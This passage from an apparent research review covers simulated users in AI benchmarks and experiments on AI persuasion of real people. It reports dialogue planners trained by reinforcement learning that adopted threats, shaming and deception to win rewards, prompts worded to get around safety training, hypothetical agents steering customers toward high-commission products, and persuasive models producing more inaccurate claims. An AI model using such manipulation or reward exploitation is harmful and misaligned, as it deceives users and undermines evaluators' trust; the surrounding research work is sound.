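CoShop's customers learn what they want but never compromise. *AcCoRD* tests agents with customers who will compromise, in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. One customer wants protein powder and insists that it be dairy-free. The customer also has a "soft" preference for powder free of genetically modified ingredients, so one that contains them would still be partly satisfying. The customer wants strawberry flavor, which isn't available, and will settle for vanilla once the agent reports this. The customer also has a "triggered"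 preference about package size, which they mention only if the agent brings up a particular size.

The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, and revealed when the agent asks | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
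| Triggered by something the agent mentions | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In the travel scenarios, an agent that misses a soft preference still gets between 0.3 and 0.7 points, so the average is bound to be higher than for firm preferences. The high scores for soft preferences therefore don't show that the model was good at finding compromises.

Every model satisfied all of a customer's preferences in fewer than 30 percent of scenarios. This low rate exaggerates how poorly the models did, because the travel scenarios have an average of 11 preferences. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of satisfying each preference would satisfy all 11 in only 31 percent of scenarios.

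The low score for triggered preferences in shopping is more informative. An agent can uncover these preferences only by volunteering details about the products, not by asking, and the agents said very little. With the standard instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 typically bought something without messaging the customer. Telling models to consider at every step whether they were unsure about the customer's preferences didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 70B instead asked so many questions that its share of completed travel tasks fell from 96 to 23 percent.

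### Helping someone decide or deciding for them

An agent that brings up new features is more useful than one that only asks questions, but it also has more influence over the customer. Suppose a shop makes most of its money on heavy boots with deep lugs. Its agent could explain the benefits of deep lugs and never mention weight. Everything it said would be true, and the customer would learn something and form a real preference, but that preference would favor the boots with the highest profit.

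CoShop can't detect this kind of steering. Whatever the agent says about a feature, the simulated customer forms the preference that matches the item the real person bought, so even a slanted explanation helps the customer find the right item. *AcCoRD* also fixes its triggered preferences in advance, in the customer's instructions. In the sweater study, any preference that participants wrote down after an explanation counted as a success, so a sales pitch could have scored as well as neutral information.

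Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had improved its predictions by changing people's opinions and then predicting the new ones. They compared people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had written a description on their own. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test question, which suggests that GPT-4 hadn't pushed people in any particular direction.

This is reassuring, but GPT-4 wasn't promoting anything, and the groups were small. If about 25 people wrote descriptions and 75 answered questions, the margin of error for a single test question could be as large as 23 percentage points. The comparison would also miss changes that cancel out, such as GPT-4 making some people more tolerant of stealing bread and others less.

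A better test would vary the agent's incentive. Researchers could randomly assign customers to two agents with the same catalog, one earning a commission on heavy boots and the other on light ones. If each agent's customers came to prefer the boots that earned it a commission, at least one agent must be steering its customers. With 200 customers in each group, a difference of about 10 percentage points would be enough to stand out from chance. An agent can also steer people by accident, for example by always showing the same boots first. To detect this, researchers could add a third group that reads an independent buying guide instead of talking with an agent.

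Asking customers a month later whether they are happy with their boots would be less useful, because someone the agent has taught to care about deep lugs will probably judge the boots by their lugs.

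## How closely simulated users match people

A simulated user can match people in how it writes, how it responds to what the AI does, or which of two AI systems appears better when tested with it. The last matters most for a benchmark, because its main purpose is to compare systems.

A simulated user can write like a person and produce success rates close to the human ones, yet still rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60 percent of people and agent B with 50 percent. A simulated user that writes stiffly gives success rates of 80 percent for A and 70 percent for B, while one that writes just like a person gives 54 and 56 percent. A developer who relied on the second would pick the worse agent. Accurate success rates still matter when someone wants to know whether a model is dangerously persuasive, and realistic responses matter when developers train an AI against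 the simulation.

### Customer service with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which users change flights or return orders. GPT-5.2 played the agent. Three people attempted each task, working from the written instructions that the simulated users normally receive.

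The researchers combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores cover behavior: style, how much information users give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each feature, the score is

100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

The table applies this formula to four features of GPT-4o's messages.

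| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares a model's ratings of the conversations with people's ratings.

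On Zhou and colleagues' index of how closely simulated users match people, the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. The index may overstate the similarity because it compares averages. A simulation in which every customer behaves identically could score well on behavior, although real customers vary a great deal.

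Writing like a person turned out to be quite separate from matching people's success rates. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but its success rates were the closest to people's in the main comparison, differing by an average of 9.6 percentage points across the difficulty levels. By comparison, groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points.

The agent still succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Its success rate was 63.6 percent with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 14-point gap, although this is the largest gap among many models. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than with people, probably because those models followed their instructions poorly.

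Zhou and colleagues blame the inflated success rates on simulated users being too cooperative. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah," while a simulated one supplies a full name, email address, order number and date, leaving the agent nothing to find out. When the agent fails, simulated customers also tend to politely try something else, whereas real ones complain.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers counted words associated with frustration across whole conversations, so they didn't measure how users respond to a particular failure. They also instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study. On 50 tasks, some features became more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

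Models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points more humanlike, a gap of more than half the length of the scale. The benchmark's automatic check, which looks at whether the database ends up in the right state, often disagreed with people. People considered 71 percent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. A simulated user could therefore match the official success rate exactly without matching people's judgments of which conversations succeeded.

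### One simulated customer for four countries

An average can hide large differences between people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

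The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose three tasks at each of six levels, from zero successes to five. This makes the simulated success rate 50 percent by design. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, where the error is the average gap between the human and simulated success rates across the six levels.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Success rate | Error, in percentage points |
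|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance, but the gap between American dialects is unlikely to be. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of Standard American English speakers and 39.4 percent of AAVE speakers. Among people over 55, the gap was 19 percentage points, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. With differences this large, a single simulated customer can't accurately represent both dialect groups.

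Small differences in the error column could be due to chance. Each group of 40 people provided about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulation would show an error of roughly 5 points.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The overall American success rate was 45.2 percent, close to the simulated 50, but the average error was 15.1 points. People succeeded at 31 percent of the tasks that had always failed in simulation and at only 39 percent of those that had succeeded three times out of five. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks that always failed in simulation probably did so by chance.

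Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of those with simulated customers but only 24 percent of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might improve the agent's use of the database when the agent mainly needed to catch misunderstandings.

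Both studies used customer-service tasks and told participants what to want. Some of the human errors may come from misreading these instructions, which wouldn't happen to customers pursuing their own goals. We therefore can't infer much about other tasks from the size of the gap, but excessive cooperation by simulated users probably matters even more in persuasion, where agreement is the outcome being measured. In preference elicitation, a simulated user who volunteers all their preferences spares the agent its main job, which is to find them out.

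The choice of simulated user also seems to matter more in persuasion. The success rate rose by 9 points when Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. In *A Thousand Faces*, changing the model that played the persuadee and judged the outcome shifted the success rate by up to 39 points.

### Simulated people who change their minds too easily

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested messages about climate change and plastic waste on three groups: real Americans, "simulated" participants (language models given the traits of those same people), and "synthetic" participants with invented traits. All three groups answered the same questions before and after reading a text or talking with a chatbot for five rounds.

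The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants but lists three groups of 1,200, which add up to 3,600. After exclusions, 1,129 real, 1,129 simulated and 1,200 synthetic participants remained, 3,458 in total.

The table shows some of the average changes, as percentages of the length of each scale.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
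| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Attitude to sustainable shopping | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

Real people barely changed. Giving the models real people's traits made the results more accurate, but the models still overestimated the change in intentions by a factor of about 15.

One question checks the simulation by asking participants how much single-use plastic they used, which a short conversation can't change. Real people gave almost the same answer afterward, but the simulated participants' answers moved by about 21 percent of the scale and the synthetic participants' by 17 percent. The models apparently gave the answers that seemed appropriate after a talk about plastic.

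The study also offers a limited test of whether synthetic participants could identify the best message. Doudkin and colleagues had used 15,000 of them to choose four of seven persuasion strategies. Across those four, changes in reported plastic use among synthetic and real participants had a correlation of −0.97, so the strategies ranked in nearly opposite orders for the two groups. But four strategies are very few for a correlation, and the changes among real participants were so close to zero that the strategies could hardly be ranked. Nobody tested the three rejected strategies on people, so they might have done better or just as badly.

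A simulated user could match a person's total change in belief without matching how that belief changed during the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* introduces PersuasionTrace, a method in which participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message. GPT-5 was the persuader, usually for four turns. Of the 84 people analyzed, 44 moved by an average of 4 points, while the other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. Asking for ratings this often may affect the answers, for instance by making people want to seem consistent.

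The researchers then tested three simulated persuadees. The first was an ordinary language model. The second also received a description of how the relevant beliefs depend on one another. In the third, a separate probability model tracked the beliefs.

They compared GPT-5 with a deliberately bad persuader that repeats "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false," followed by the proposition, on every turn. Both persuadees that relied on a language model for their beliefs moved more in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the ordinary model's belief moved by 89 points after the repeated assertion and by less than 1 point after real arguments.

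The bad persuader therefore ranked second of six persuaders with the ordinary language model as the simulated user, and first with the language model that received the description. With the probability model, it ranked last. The six also included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The probability model's ranking is more plausible, but the people in the study talked only with GPT-5, so there is no human ranking to compare it with.

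In PersuasionTrace, the simulated users that looked much more human were barely better at predicting what people would believe. An LLM judge rated how human the conversations looked, giving the probability model 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary language model 65. The researchers also tried to reproduce individual people's beliefs about one proposition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the probability model, 0.145 for each of the other two, and 0.151 when the prediction came from another person with similar starting beliefs. PersuasionTrace describes its findings as provisional.

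The 2024 donation study by Hong and colleagues points in a similar direction, since its persuaders ranked differently with simulated persuadees than with people.

### Pretending not to know

Simulating a student is harder than simulating a customer, because the model can usually answer correctly from the start. It has to respond as if it couldn't, and then begin to answer correctly when the teaching is good enough.

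Consider a student who calculates 82 − 25 = 63 by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. An explanation of borrowing should help. An explanation of some other mistake shouldn't help much, and neither should just hearing that the answer is wrong. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this idea into a test. Their selective flip score is

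(share corrected after the right explanation) − (average share corrected after the other two kinds of feedback)

A score of 1 means the student corrects the answer only when the feedback addresses the actual mistake, and a score of 0 means the content of the feedback doesn't affect whether the student corrects the answer.

| Model playing the student | Corrected after the right explanation | Corrected after an explanation of a different mistake | Corrected after hearing only that the answer is wrong | Score |
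|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

All seven models scored close to zero on these arithmetic problems, and the models that were best at math generally scored lowest. As a result, a tutor that diagnosed every mistake would succeed with 96 percent of the students simulated by GPT-OSS-120B, and a tutor that only said "try again" would succeed with 93 percent, which makes these students nearly useless for telling good tutors from bad ones.

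The models had received only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, which made the task harder. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. In another experiment, the student first had to explain its reasoning, and several models described the misconception accurately but still dropped it as soon as they received any feedback.

The test also assumes that good students shouldn't correct themselves after a vague hint. Real students sometimes do, especially after a careless slip. Do and colleagues didn't measure real students' scores, which could be well below 1, though a score as low as 0.02 would be surprising.

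*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies models that simulate children for teacher training. The models received a detailed list of what the child knows and misunderstands, with instructions to stick to it. The researchers examined 130 conversations that each contained at least one departure from the list, so their data can't show how common departures are. In two of the three scenarios, most departures were cases where the simulated child knew too much.

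They then recreated those situations. GPT-5.3-chat again showed too much knowledge 62 percent of the time when it received only the teacher's last question about subtraction, and 88 percent of the time when it received the whole earlier conversation. In a science scenario, the rate rose from 22 to 37 percent. Checking a simulated student with isolated questions can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be in a lesson.

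More capable models generally did better in this study, which seems to contradict the previous one. The detailed instructions may explain the difference, since stronger models are better at following them. The case selection also favors models other than GPT-5.3-chat, because Xu and colleagues chose situations in which that model had already failed. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason longer before replying made it slightly worse in conversations. These children were never supposed to learn anything, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have passed only half the test.

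Researchers can compare simulations with real lessons instead of guessing how students behave. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 online conversations between math tutors and middle school students. They had a model read each conversation up to a certain point and write the student's next message.

When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only 2 percent of the time and tended to answer correctly instead. This result bears on the earlier tutoring study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, because GPT-4.1's instructions came almost unchanged from that study. Small Llama models trained on the real conversations were much better at imitating how students write, but they reproduced only 5 to 8 percent of the mistakes. Even when GPT-4.1 received a summary of what the student was going to do, it reproduced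 just 19 percent.

Predicting exactly which mistake a child will make next may be impossible, so low scores don't by themselves show that a model is a poor simulated student. A tutoring benchmark only needs the right mix of mistakes across many students. GPT-4.1 didn't produce that mix either, because it answered correctly too often.

Current models therefore don't play ignorant students convincingly when they are only instructed to, but training can help. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write examples of students who respond only to the right explanation, then trained a small Qwen model on them, which raised its selective flip score by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on a broader set of math problems. This shows that a model can learn to hold on to a misconception, but not that it then learns at the same rate as a child. Until someone compares the two rates, a simulated student's learning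 gain may mostly measure how quickly the model stops playing ignorant.

Adak and colleagues recommend keeping the correct answer separate from the description of the student, though removing the answer from the prompt doesn't remove it from the model. They also recommend changing the description to see whether the behavior changes with it, and checking the results with real students.

The same problem can affect simulated customers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to play people who know nothing about a product. The models still rated real products differently from invented ones with similar descriptions. Uninformed people might also show some of this difference, since they could like one name better, so the researchers call for a human comparison. But a shopping agent could get credit for a good recommendation when the simulated customer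 recognized the product from the model's training data.

### How training exploits a simulated user

A small error in a simulation can become a large one when developers use the simulation to train an AI. Suppose that logical and emotional appeals each persuade 50 percent of people, but the simulation gives logical appeals a success rate of 55 percent. An AI that maximizes its reward will eventually use logical appeals all the time and lose the ability to adapt to the person. The error can come from a simulated user that responds too readily to logic, or from an LLM judge that gives logical arguments higher scores.

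Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, looked for this effect in four dialogue planners, programs that choose a strategy for each message. The tasks were haggling over secondhand goods, emotional support and asking for donations. The researchers measured the variety of strategies by entropy, which is higher when a planner uses many strategies equally often. On the donation task, with GPT-4.1 in every role, a simple prompt had an entropy of 2.08, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning had 0.26. If these values are in bits, the first is roughly equivalent to using four strategies equally often, and the second to using hardly more than one.

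Using one strategy isn't necessarily a mistake, because it might be the best one. To find out where the preferences came from, Huang and colleagues rotated GPT-4.1, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B through the roles of planner's own model, simulated user and judge. They tested all 27 combinations with each planner and task (324 experiments), then compared the mix of strategies on a scale where 1 means identical.

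In haggling, changing the simulated user lowered the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.4, while changing one of the other models lowered it only to between 0.6 and 0.8. The planners had therefore learned what works on a particular model rather than in general. The judge's preferences also had an effect, but a smaller one. The paper is unclear about where the judge matters most, because its figures point to persuasion but its explanation points to emotional support.

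The researchers trained with a greater variety of simulated people, as is often suggested, by giving them different personalities and decision-making styles. The planners' preferences became slightly stronger, if they changed at all, but the differences were not statistically significant. All the personalities still ran on the same underlying model, and a clearly labeled "emotional" user may be even easier to exploit.

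In the last experiment, the planners could also use bad behavior, such as threats in haggling and shaming or deception in fundraising. They used these strategies more often over ten rounds of training, and their success rates frequently rose too. In one conversation, a buyer warned the seller about the cost of removing an unsold sofa set, dismissed its style and brought the price down from $550 to $420.

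The researchers worded their prompts to get around the models' safety training, so ordinary systems might behave better. They also didn't test the tactics on people. Some real sellers might give in to threats too. If so, the simulation would be accurate, and the problem would be the reward, which depends only on the deal.

### What a simulated user can do without imitating people

Supporters of simulated users can reply that many tests don't need realism. To test whether an agent can combine two facts from different points in a conversation, researchers can write a user who reveals one fact early and the other late, even though real people are less orderly. Dutta and colleagues took this approach when they restricted what their simulated users could say.

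*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated users on realism, and also on how many of an agent's functions they trigger, how varied the resulting sequences of actions are, and how many distinct failures they expose. An unrealistic simulated customer that exposes ten faults may be more useful to a developer than a realistic one that exposes two. But an LLM judge identifies the failures, so a judge that flags them too readily would inflate the simulated user's score.

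This defense works for claims about what an agent can do under stated conditions. If a tutor gives away the answer to a scripted student, the developers have found a fault whether or not the student is realistic. But the test doesn't show how often the tutor would do this with real children, or whether a rival tutor would teach them more.

An unrealistic simulation can also be good enough for training if the trained model works with real people. CollabLLM and the model trained by Pranav M R and colleagues both learned from simulated users and then helped real ones. In both cases, the evidence that the training worked is the results with real users rather than the realism of the simulation.

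As a compromise for benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers compare many agents in simulation, have people repeat a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same. This check is practical if the agents differ clearly. Researchers would need about 385 conversations with each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues collected about 495 conversations with people, but all with the same agent.

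## Experiments on whether people change their minds

Simulated people change their minds too easily, so estimates of how persuasive AI is have to come from experiments with real people. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. They then either talk with a persuader or serve as controls, and rate the statement again. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, usually adjusting for differences in their initial ratings.

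Without a control group, subtracting each person's first rating from the second can give a misleading result, as two hypothetical studies illustrate.

| Invented study | Average rating of people who talked with the AI | Average rating of the control group | Raw change after talking with the AI | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only opponents of the policy take part | 30 before, 42 after | 30 before, 35 after | 12 | 7 |
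| A scandal about the policy breaks during the study | 50 before, 50 after | 50 before, 44 after | 0 | 6 |

In the first study, some people count as opponents only because they gave an unusually low rating, perhaps after misreading the statement. Their second rating is likely to be more typical, so the average rises by 5 points even without persuasion. In the second study, the AI prevented a 6-point fall, even though it seems to have had no effect.

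The first rating is still useful because it makes the comparison more precise. Final ratings vary widely, mostly because people disagreed to begin with. Suppose their standard deviation is 30 points and the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.9. Adjusting for the first rating reduces the unexplained standard deviation to 30 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 13 points. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.6, which matters when the effects are only a few points.

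Even with an active control group, part of a measured effect may be politeness. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for a policy can guess which answer the researchers hope for, while someone who talked about cooking can't.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so it is mainly useful for showing which changes to a model affected its persuasiveness.

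| Change to the model | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly due to chance |
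| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of general text, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Using the reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 to 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards that cover only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

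According to the paper's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The 27 percent increase was from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Personal information helped surprisingly little. It added 0.4 points, only about 5 percent of the average effect on real people, whereas access to the client's profile raised persuasion scores by 18 percent in the simulations by Han and colleagues. Every model could read what people wrote during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the benefit of knowing things like their age, party and initial opinion in advance. Understanding the other person may still be useful.

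Models told to use "deep canvassing," in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. This result is awkward for the theory of goal-directed dialogue. Asking questions may have used up turns that the model could have filled with evidence.

Hackenburg and his coauthors found that GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found effects of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear benefit from either interaction or tailored messages. Hackenburg's study had far more participants, so it could detect smaller differences. But more turns probably also meant more text, as with Cheng and You's extra rounds, so a longer fixed message would have been a better comparison.

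The amount of information seems to explain much of the pattern. The researchers counted the factual claims each model made, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

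### More claims, more errors

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.84).

When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while training on successful conversations raised it by 5 points and left persuasion unchanged.

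The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These combinations produced 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A person talking with one of these models would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

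False claims may be a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. *How do AI models persuade*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. To test whether false claims make a model more persuasive, the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

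### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments around recent elections in which AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

| Election | Candidate the AI supported | Increase in the share choosing that candidate, compared with people who talked with the rival's AI |
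|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These numbers measure the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions, so they probably overstate the effect one campaign's chatbot would have by itself. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the chatbot supporting her. This raw change has all the problems described above, though outside events have little time to affect the result when a conversation takes only a few minutes.

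Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the typical shift at 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale of preference between Harris and Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. The comparison favors the AI because the participants had agreed to spend several minutes on the conversation. They also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. A real voter who knew this might end the conversation.

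The Canadian experiment provides more direct evidence that facts matter. Conversations with the AI raised the share of participants choosing Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points under the standard instructions, but by only 2.5 when the AI had to avoid facts and evidence. For Carney and the Polish candidates, this restriction made no statistically significant difference to vote choice. Vargiu and Nai note that AI models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates.

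### AI against expert humans

None of this shows whether a person could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, persuadees discussed one of ten British policies by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The active control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical subject.

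A fair comparison requires people who are good at persuading, want to win and have had time to prepare. The researchers went to unusual lengths to find and equip them:

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
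| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Received the issues a week early | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | 16 hours of paid preparation in total, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

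Pay for each conversation depended on how persuasive the person was compared with the AI, so the tournament winners and debaters had a direct incentive to match it. The debaters also voted on which policies everyone, including the AI, had to argue for, and this should have helped them most.

For the coaching, the debaters talked with the AI, read its instructions and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 50 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the researchers calculated it separately for each experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.)

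The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

Some conditions still favored the AI. Its instructions used the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The humans had to type every message during the conversation and could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers imposed these rules to keep out AI-generated text, but a real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. The canvassers were also doing an unfamiliar job, since their firm usually talks with people rather than typing to them.

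### Is speed part of the skill?

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as the debaters and write messages of about the same length.

With a delay and shorter messages, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6), and factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Both limits applied at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

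One reading is that speed is part of the AI's ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits "artificial constraints." Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes one of the winning models, but the argument is sound for anyone worried about political manipulation, because a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down.

The unrestricted contest may instead have mostly measured typing speed. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. Speaking at a typical 150 words a minute, they could have said about 240 words in the same 95 seconds, nearly as many as the AI wrote. An AI that had to speak would lose most of its speed advantage, because people can listen only so fast. The experiments therefore don't show that AI would beat these debaters in a spoken conversation.

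The unrestricted result is the right one for judging what AI can do to public opinion through text, but the restricted result is more informative about conversational skill. A draw with champion debaters who had prepared for weeks is still impressive, though the AI may have had a slight advantage because its conversations lasted longer. It wrote about 350 words per conversation (6.4 turns of 55 words), while the coached debaters wrote about 280. Without the limits, the AI wrote about 1,900.

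The results fit the idea that people respond to the sheer number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75 percent. Persuadees were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with persuadees' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. However, the researchers didn't randomly vary the number of claims independently, so another feature of long messages could be responsible.

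### Raising money for Save the Children

Changing someone's opinion doesn't guarantee that they will act on it, and an earlier study of petitions and donations found that effects on opinions and actions can be uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether persuasion could increase donations in their fourth experiment. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, each persuadee could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

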